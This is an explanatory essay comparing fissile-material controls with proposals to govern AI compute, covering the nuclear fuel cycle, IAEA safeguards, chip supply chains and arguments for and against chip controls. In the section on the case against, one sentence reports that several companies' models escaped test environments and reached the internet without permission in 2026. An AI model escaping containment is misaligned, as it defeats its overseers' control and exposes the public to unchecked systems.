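# Fissile material control as an analogy for governing AI compute

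## What are fissile material and AI compute?

Fissile material is the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and no state can build a nuclear weapon without it. AI compute is the computing power that developers use to create and run artificial intelligence models, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Governments have counted fissile material, inspected the places that hold it and restricted its sale since the 1950s. In recent years some researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed similar controls for AI chips, while critics have argued that the comparison is misleading. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) side mostly with the critics, but they accept the comparison's starting point, that a nuclear explosion and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) both require finite physical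 inputs.

### From ore to bomb material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons. In fissile isotopes (isotopes are forms of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons), even a slow neutron can cause a split, so the neutrons released from one nucleus can split others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites worldwide, lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as examples of fissile isotopes, and these two matter most for power and weapons. Uranium-238 splits only when struck by fast neutrons and cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

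Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, which is why turning ore into anything useful takes so many steps. *The nuclear fuel cycle*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration, describes the process in the United States. Mills crush the ore and extract the uranium with chemicals. A ton of ore yields one to four pounds of yellowcake, a concentrate that is usually black or brown despite its name. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. None of these steps changes the mix of isotopes.

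Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate them using the tiny difference in their weight. Nearly all of today's plants do this with centrifuges, cylinders that spin gas containing uranium at very high speed. Slightly more of the heavier uranium-238 drifts to the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle with a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next.

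Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. Most power reactors run on fuel of 3% to 5%. Weapons-grade uranium is usually above 90%, because purer material makes for a smaller bomb. These percentages give a poor idea of the effort involved, and it helps to count atoms. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and suppose that a plant could strip out uranium-238 without losing any of the 7:

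| Grade | Share of uranium-235 | Atoms remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| Typical reactor fuel | 4% | 175 |
| Lower limit of HEU | 20% | 35 |
| Weapons-grade | 90% | 8 |

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms leaves reactor fuel, at 4% uranium-235, and removing another 167 leaves weapons-grade uranium, at about 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and effort isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the standard formula for enrichment work gives a similar result. With 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, about two-thirds of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 4%. Both stages use the same machines, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated in 2024) warns that an operator can reconfigure a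 commercial enrichment plant to make highly enriched uranium.

The 20% line is partly a convention. In an appendix to *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the SIPRI yearbook (Kristensen and Korda 2026), Frieß, Kütt, Mian and Podvig cite studies which found that uranium enriched to more than 10% could make a practical weapon. The IAEA has nonetheless kept the 20% line, and most national and international rules on protecting nuclear material follow it.

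Plutonium, by contrast, is made in a reactor. Fuel makers turn the enriched gas into uranium dioxide powder, press the powder into pellets, seal the pellets in long metal tubes and bundle the tubes into assemblies. The fuel then typically spends about three years in the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. During that time, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays, in two steps, into plutonium-239. The spent fuel is roughly 96% uranium, 1% plutonium and 3% waste.

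Some countries treat this spent fuel as waste. The United States, for example, stores it in pools and casks and has no permanent repository for it. Other countries reprocess the fuel, dissolving it and separating the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Reprocessing is simpler than enrichment in one respect, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. But spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote-controlled equipment. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90% plutonium-239, which a state gets by running its reactor for that purpose. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel contains a lower share of plutonium-239, but the SIPRI appendix still classes it as usable in weapons, even in a simple design.

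Producing fissile material is harder than designing a bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the lack of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons, and the history of the first bombs supports this view. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, spent roughly $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of it went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. The Hiroshima bomb brought two pieces of highly enriched uranium together quickly, a method simple enough that its makers used it in war without a full test. Plutonium needs a harder design, in which explosives squeeze a sphere evenly from all sides, and the Americans tested it before using it in war. A state that has the material still needs engineers, explosives and a way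 to deliver the weapon.

*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Russia and the United States own more than nine-tenths of the HEU. The IAEA plans its inspections around the amount of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

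### The treaty and its inspectors

The IAEA began work in 1957. Its founders gave it two jobs that are in tension: spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checking that states do not use what they receive for military purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, made those checks part of a bargain. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civil nuclear energy and promises them access to the technology. India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons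 and never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

IAEA safeguards aim to detect diversion of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react. A state declares this material and the sites that hold it, and records every transfer. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements (material balance accounting) and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Most IAEA members have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more ways to look for undeclared activities. Each state remains responsible for protecting its material from theft. The duty to accept safeguards falls on states without nuclear weapons, but nuclear-armed states hold most of the material. Based on IPFM's figures, international safeguards and foreign monitoring together cover less than 1% of the world's HEU and less than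 a third of its separated plutonium.

### Chips, training runs and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which produces its output through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations using numbers called weights. In training, the developer sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network data such as text or images, measuring how far its output is from what it should be, and adjusting every weight slightly. This takes enormous amounts of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a person types a question and the network computes an answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular service produces answers for millions of people all day.

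The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, and many of the sums can run at the same time. That suits graphics processors, which engineers originally developed to draw images on screens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report that much of the later debate builds on, uses "AI chip" for the high-end, data-centre descendants of these processors, not the chips in games consoles or laptops. Developers connect thousands of AI chips with fast cables so that they work as a single machine, called a cluster. The data centre is the building that houses the cluster, along with its power supply and cooling.

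AI compute is measured in operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Operations measure the amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them would need about 58 days at full speed. In practice the run would take some months, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

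Such estimates come from outside the companies. Developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes. Newer models may well have used more training compute than Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure of about 1.3×10^27 operations for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this is one person's guess. The trend is better established than any single figure. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some governments already attach legal duties to models above a given number of operations, known as a compute threshold.

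Training produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips for inference can run the model without repeating the training.

The world's AI chips are used for more than training well-known models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides leading developers' use of compute into research, training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

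### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, in California, designs the largest share of the AI chips on sale, and AMD is its main American competitor. Google and Amazon design their own for use in their data centres. Instead of owning chip factories, all four companies send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the other firms that manufacture chips at or near the same precision.

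The foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the material beneath. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it.

A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so each AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. Packaging joins the memory to the processor on a shared base, and TSMC also does much of this work. The supply chain is less concentrated after packaging, with many firms building servers and buyers that include cloud companies, AI developers, governments and universities.

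At some steps in the AI chip supply chain, the whole world depends on one to three companies, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, in its summary of the report by Sastry and colleagues. In 2022, AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, though both shares must have risen since, with the boom that followed ChatGPT. China is building its own supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips and the foundry SMIC manufactures them with older lithography machines, because export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of the country.

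## Who compares chips with uranium, and what corresponds to what?

The fullest comparison of chips with uranium is "The Compute-Uranium Analogy", an appendix to Sastry and colleagues' 2024 report. It compares the steps from uranium ore to bomb material with the steps from chip to AI model. Cullen O'Keefe and Haydn Belfield, who helped write it, have also proposed international agreements that would treat chips much as the nuclear rules treat fissile material.

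### Training as enrichment

The appendix matches the steps like this:

| Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Raw materials |
| Mining | Chip fabrication |
| Yellowcake | AI chips |
| Enrichment | Training |
| Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | Model below or above some level of capability |

Both routes end in something with safe and harmful uses. Quality is measured by enrichment level for uranium and by operations per watt for chips (how much arithmetic a chip does for the power it draws). The steps in both routes are slow, difficult and capital-intensive, so a government has a chance to watch them.

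Sastry and colleagues find the parallel encouraging because governments have, more or less, managed the risks of uranium enrichment for decades. Much of that work is bookkeeping, backed by export controls, inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track AI chips in the same way, from the factory to the data centre, and think this would be easier in one respect because chip production depends on fewer companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, restricts a list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on one company.

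They also concede several problems with the comparison. The nuclear rules grew out of crises and decades of political fights, which left a patchwork instead of a single standard. Chips give off no radiation, so border detectors can't pick them up and inspectors can't check them with the instruments they use on uranium. It is easier to guess what enriched uranium is for than what a capable model is for, since the model has many more uses. Nuclear history also has no real parallel to the release of model weights, which lets other people skip the training.

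Even so, Sastry and colleagues call the nuclear regime a proof of concept. The world has produced large amounts of nuclear power without a case of nuclear terrorism, and they think the regime is "likely" part of the reason.

### Material, machine or plant

The biggest problem with the table appears in a footnote to the appendix. Training processes data, and chips are where the processing happens. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest matching a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant instead. Their list of similarities already mixes the two versions. It pairs enrichment level, which describes a product, with operations per watt, which describes a machine and so properly corresponds to the efficiency of a centrifuge.

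The uranium atoms in a fuel rod were once in the ore, but no part of a chip ends up in the model. When training finishes, the chips can be used to train another one.

Each match suggests a different kind of rule. A regulator that treats chips as material will want to know how many there are, where they are and how many are too many, as the IAEA does with its 25 kilograms of uranium-235. But a stock of uranium-235 doesn't grow over time, and a bomb uses it up. Chips can be reused, so the total computation they can do grows the longer they run. A training run the size of Grok 4's, 58 days' work for 100,000 H100 chips, would take 10,000 of them about 19 months, and the owner could then start another. A cap on chips therefore limits how fast computation can be done, but it limits the total amount only if it comes with a time limit.

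If chips are machines, the regulator should care about their capacity and how long a given set would take to produce something dangerous. Nuclear policy also limits machines: exporting countries restrict sales of centrifuges and their specialised parts, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped the number of centrifuges that Iran could run. But a centrifuge produces nothing without uranium gas, so governments can restrict the machine, the feed or both, and material balance accounting tracks the feed. The feed for AI training is data, which is plentiful and easy to copy, so chip controls would have to work without comparable controls on the feed.

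The machine comparison also understates what chip controls could do. A finished model needs chips every time someone uses it, although far fewer than its training took, whereas a finished bomb can be set off without a centrifuge. A government that controls chips therefore has some control over how widely people can use a model, even after the weights have leaked.

Treating data centres like enrichment plants would lead to rules about buildings. Owners would declare their large sites, perhaps get licences for them, and let inspectors in. A few hundred smuggled chips would matter little under such rules because they are too few to count as a plant. But an enrichment plant only enriches uranium, while a large data centre may train a model in one hall and answer customers' questions in the next. An inspector who confirms a data centre's size and location therefore learns less than one who does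 the same at an enrichment plant.

Another view is that only the trained model matters, as the equivalent of highly enriched uranium. A government that took this view would care most about securing the weights and controlling who may publish them, and about chips only as a means to those ends.

### Who uses the comparison

People compared AI with nuclear technology well before anyone proposed counting chips. In 2019, Bill Gates described both as promising and dangerous. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of the academic literature, early studies often looked at the 1940s, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and argued about how to control it. One of them, Leo Szilard, tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it gained 100 million users within months, according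 to Klyman and Piliero. Since then, researchers have looked more often at the later nuclear period of treaties, inspectors and export rules. Hatz thinks this reflects the speed of AI development, and she warns that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can study it.

The heads of AI companies mostly borrow the idea of an international inspection agency. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international body similar to the IAEA. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reports that Hassabis didn't explicitly endorse the comparison but held up the IAEA as an example. Such an agency could inspect chips,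 data centres or models, so the proposal doesn't depend on which of them corresponds to uranium.

O'Keefe and Belfield instead borrow a bargain from nuclear policy. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal would let countries get nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. In Hatz's summary, members of O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) would commit to regulating the most capable AI at home, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and together restricting the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. Under Belfield's version, which follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states with strong enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips.

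Any such club has to explain why outsiders should accept it. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand nuclear technology to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. China could easily see an American-led chip club the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

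In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang borrow from nuclear deterrence as well as non-proliferation. Their non-proliferation proposals include securing chips and model weights. Their deterrence proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rests on the threat that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. Because rivals might attack data centres, they want countries to build them away from cities. In this part of the argument, a data centre corresponds more closely to a missile silo than to an enrichment plant.

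Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared AI chips to nuclear weapons and has suggested that future AI systems may resemble nuclear materials. In January 2026 The Irish Times (2026) reported that he had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In an essay that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered on 10 June, he wrote that the best comparison for AI systems is, for now, with cars, airplanes or drugs. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile column, quotes him as writing in the essay that a time may come, perhaps soon, when the most powerful systems "look less like airplanes and automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials".

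Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, builds on the phrase in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* (2026). He keeps Amodei's qualifier "may" but argues that governments should control AI like nuclear technology now. He asks why a company can build something that its own chief executive compares to nuclear material when no company may build a nuclear weapon. But different rules apply to nuclear material and nuclear weapons. American power companies own the enriched uranium in their reactors and hold it under government licence. If advanced models are like nuclear material, the precedent is strict licensing of private firms, and a ban on private ownership follows only if the models are like bombs.

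### The case against

AI Frontiers, an online magazine, published the most direct attack on the comparison in June 2025. The commentary's first objection is that AI is used much more widely than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and fission's most important use in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of them have nothing to do with weapons. The commentary accepts that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction but says it is uncertain how real that danger is. It adds that having physics graduates also helps a country build such weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons.

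The commentary also argues that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere, and that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to China, Chinese firms have strong commercial reasons to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

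This is a good argument about chips, but it makes nuclear material look easier to control than it is. The commentary describes plutonium and enriched uranium as specialised minerals, but states have to make both, and Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all built centrifuge plants despite export controls. The nuclear bottleneck is mostly machinery and skill, as it is for chips. The point about money is stronger, because a country that learns to make good AI chips can sell them in a huge market, whereas a secret enrichment plant only costs money.

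The remaining objection is that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it. Non-proliferation achieves nearly all of its purpose if it keeps a state just short of its first bomb, but a state limited to half the chips still has slower or weaker versions of the same tools. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but considers this unproven. Anyone who expects such a breakthrough will find the nuclear comparison much more persuasive, and I suspect this expectation divides the two camps more than any fact about chips does.

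The two sides differ less than they seem to on what chip controls can achieve, though. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls delay access to a technology but can't prevent it permanently. Sastry and colleagues, in their list of open research questions, suggest that controls on compute may affect when countries get a capability rather than whether they do.

The American journal Foreign Affairs published another essay on the subject in September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika has translated into Russian. The essay repeats familiar objections that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI, and that private companies build AI while states built the bomb. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the essay, adds that AI models are easy to copy. The essay's more original argument is that people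 who hold up the nuclear regime as an example idealize it.

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today nine do. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, many states gave up their weapons programmes for reasons other than the treaty and the inspectors, which admirers of the regime credit. South Korea and Taiwan stopped after heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and threats to end military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland decided the weapons cost too much, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build weapons despite the regime.

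These cases weaken the claim that the nuclear system is a proof of concept, but they don't refute it. The United States had to know about South Korea's programme before it could press Seoul to end it, and inspection is partly meant to find hidden work. The cost that deterred Sweden and Switzerland came largely from the difficulty of making fissile material, a bottleneck that chip controls try to reproduce. The cases do show that counting and inspection worked alongside a superpower's willingness to threaten and reward its allies. A chip regime would probably need the same willingness.

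The essay also points out that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Several companies reported in 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and reached the internet without permission. This alarmed officials in Washington but caused no large-scale harm, and the essay argues that such incidents probably can't sustain political support for lasting oversight. It still argues that the world should not wait for a disaster. Sastry and colleagues draw a similar lesson from how nuclear rules developed through successive crises, and want governments to act before dangerous model weights are widely available.

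Some nuclear specialists object more to the habit of comparing AI with nuclear technology than to particular comparisons. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that, as with nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent task is to govern AI domestically before attempting international frameworks.

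### Can a loose comparison still be useful?

Hatz defends the comparison without claiming that the two technologies are much alike. She searched two databases of academic articles, a preprint server and the web for works in English that drew on nuclear history to discuss governing AI, then searched their reference lists for more. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations about AI, or only argued for extending existing international law to particular uses such as AI weapons. This left 43 works.

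Hatz sorts the studies into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a powerful technology, including whether secrecy works. In one study from this group, Toby Ord (2022) notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concludes that an AI developer can't count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety research. The second area is security and rivalry between states. Most scholars in this group reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI isn't a specific weapon. The third is international institutions, and most of the papers that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress how badly the model fits. The fourth is safety regulation within countries, with lessons from nuclear power on licensing, liability and accident reports. Hatz finds this last group quite optimistic.

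Her main claim is that researchers use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity. They borrow vocabulary from nuclear strategy to discuss deterrence and stability, and they draw warnings from nuclear history, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The history also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, because governments in the 1940s seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control. Researchers can also learn from the differences, for example by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

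I think this is right, but it only describes how researchers use the comparison, and her selection rules favoured people who already thought it was instructive. The finding also doesn't help much with chips. The Baruch Plan can serve as a warning even if chips don't resemble uranium. But a proposal to count chips, inspect the buildings that hold them and stop their sale copies the nuclear method, which works only if chips share the properties that make it possible to count, find and withhold uranium.

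## What difference does it make that chips are mass-produced commercial goods?

Private companies built the AI chip industry to serve paying customers, and it is now many times larger than the nuclear industry, which governments built and which has stayed fairly small. This difference affects how much a control costs, who pays for it and how much a government can demand.

### The two industries in numbers

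In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The agency safeguards well over 200,000 significant quantities of material (a significant quantity is the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out), and most of it is plutonium still inside spent fuel. The agency's regular budget for this work is roughly €160 million a year.

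Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Rosatom in Russia, CNNC in China, Orano in France and Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners. Power reactors need about 50 million units of enrichment work a year, and in recent years utilities have mostly paid between $100 and $200 a unit. The market is therefore worth roughly $5 billion to $10 billion a year.

Chips come in much larger numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and that Nvidia had sold about half of them. Most of these shipped recently. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and about 790,000 H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) in the third quarter of 2024. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, put shipments of high-end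 AI chips for data centres at more than 10 million for 2025.

These are estimates, because chip companies don't consistently publish what they sell. According to the documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of a typical range is about twice the lower end, and the totals include retired chips. Even so, the direction is clear. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, while the world's enrichment capacity has changed little over the past decade.

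The gap in revenue is even wider. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier. At that rate, Nvidia takes in as much in about a week as all the world's enrichment companies do in a year.

Because chips are mass-produced commercial goods, inspectors' wages are not much of an obstacle to controlling them. A levy of 0.05% on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise more than the IAEA spends on safeguards from its regular budget. The main cost of controlling chips is the effect on the people who make, buy and use them.

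### Public uranium, private chips

In the United States, the government owned nearly everything nuclear before there was a commercial industry to regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's plants at the start of 1947. The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and, with minor exceptions, of every plant that could produce it. Anyone else holding such material had to give it up for compensation. Congress also barred patents on producing fissile material, made information about producing it secret as soon as it existed, and allowed the death penalty for people who passed on such secrets to harm the country.

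Private companies entered the nuclear industry in stages. From 1954 they could build and own reactors under licence, but the Commission kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to them. It charged them for the material they used up or lost, which gave them a reason to measure it carefully. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of reactor fuel, with leasing to end by 1973. The government kept running the country's enrichment business until 1998, when it sold the business.

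Other countries began in much the same way, and some of the original public ownership remains. Russia owns Rosatom, China owns CNNC, the French state controls Orano, and the British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear community, makes it the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in its member states, although companies may use what they have lawfully acquired.

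So the American government could set conditions as an owner as well as a regulator. A utility that wanted fuel had to accept the terms of the lease, and this harmed no existing business because there was none. Each reform gave companies something new in return for accepting rules. By the time they could own fuel, government licensing and record-keeping had been in place for 18 years.

Chips have the opposite history. The American military and space programme bought most of the first integrated circuits in the early 1960s, but from private firms that kept their designs and factories. AI chips developed from graphics processors, which were sold to consumers for playing computer games. Governments and universities still owned much of the largest equipment in the early years of modern AI, but companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers grew from about 40% in 2019 to about 80%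 in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

This growth doesn't need government funding, because cloud companies and AI developers buy chips expecting to earn the money back. Nvidia is confident enough in those buyers to have promised its suppliers $390 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A government that wanted the kind of power over chips that the Atomic Energy Commission had over fissile material would have to take it from companies that already own the chips and have large sums at stake. It could still tax chips, license exports or attach conditions to its own purchases, but it would be bargaining with the industry, whereas the Commission mostly gave instructions.

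### Why the same control costs more

Uranium is used in bulk mainly to make electricity and bombs. A government monitors the uranium until it is inside the reactor, and again when the spent fuel comes out. It can ignore the thousands of ways customers use the electricity, because they can't turn it back into bomb material.

Critics of strict chip controls point out that chips are general-purpose goods, and that a data centre sells computation that customers can use for almost anything, including training their own models. A control aimed at dangerous training therefore can't stop at the data centre the way safeguards stop at the reactor. It has to extend to at least the larger customers, and if regulators can't tell forbidden from permitted computation at a distance, they have to look into what those customers are doing.

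Even the biggest companies use their chips for several purposes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three broad ones: renting chips to AI developers and other customers, training and running their own models, and powering products such as search features and the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI can't tell which of the three uses the most computing power, but it considers the advertising and recommendation systems highly lucrative for Google and Meta. Those systems have no obvious connection to the dangers that chip controls are supposed to prevent.

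Regulatory mistakes are expensive because chip sales are so large. If a licensing rule wrongly blocked one in fifty of Nvidia's data-centre sales, the company would lose about $8.6 billion a year at its current sales rate, or about as much as the whole enrichment market is worth. The buyers would also be unable to use the chips as planned. Delaying a shipment of reactor fuel causes real trouble too, but for one utility, which usually has some fuel in stock and other power stations to fall back on.

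Critics also worry that an office deciding who may have computing power would have influence over almost every industry, and that a government trying to entrench itself could abuse that influence. Nuclear regulators never had that kind of power, because a country that can't get uranium can generate electricity from gas instead.

How much it matters that chips are commercial goods depends on the control. A register of chip owners would cost very little compared with chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and it wouldn't stop anyone from using them. A worldwide cap on chips would be enormously expensive. Some people who make the argument about general use accept export controls and rules requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, and object only to caps and close monitoring. The nuclear regime has both cheap and strict controls, so cost is a good argument against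 copying all of it but a fairly weak one against copying its bookkeeping.

### Would it be enough to control the best chips?

Supporters of controls reply that they want to regulate only the top class of data-centre chips, which would leave phones, laptops and games consoles alone. They are right that such a rule would cover relatively few chips. Epoch AI's count of 20 million leaves out gaming processors and chips for self-driving cars, and the semiconductor industry sells something like a trillion chips of all kinds every year.

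Confining a rule to the best chips does less to reduce its economic cost. Data centres now bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so the top class of chips makes up most of its business. The chips that train the most advanced models also serve the advertisers, search users and cloud customers described above. The leading AI developers probably use less than half of all AI compute, so such a rule would mostly affect other users.

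A commercial industry also has good reason to design products that fall just outside the rule. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, after the United States restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, until Washington banned that too a year later. Epoch AI counts an H800 as a full H100 because it does arithmetic at the same speed. Nvidia had slowed the links between chips instead. The next version, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's peak speed, and Washington restricted it in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these Chinese versions made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales of AI chips while they were legal.

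Many research reactors similarly run on fuel enriched to 19.75%, just below the line for highly enriched uranium. But the market for this fuel is tiny, and the fuel is still under safeguards. Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of chips just below the export-control line, and each new version forced US officials to decide again where to set that line.

AI Frontiers argues that if freely available models that lag slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, no small group of chips or companies is left to control. This is a strong objection to a rule meant to limit ordinary misuse. It matters less to someone who mainly fears the most capable future systems, because developers still need a great many of the best chips to train those. A rule for the top class makes sense for that narrower purpose, provided its supporters admit that it will also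 cover many harmless users.

### A few owners, and everyone else

The ownership figures are more encouraging. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google's share alone is about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A regulator could bring most of the stock under a rule by dealing with five companies, all experienced at following regulations, whereas the IAEA has to deal with 1,300 sites.

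The rest is still a lot of computing power. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips, which leaves about 24% for everyone else. If Google's computing power, equal to 5 million H100s, is a quarter of the total, that 24% equals about 4.8 million H100s. That is enough for nearly 50 clusters that could each have trained Grok 4 in two months, although many of the chips are scattered among small owners who couldn't use them together. Epoch AI doesn't give a full breakdown of the owners.

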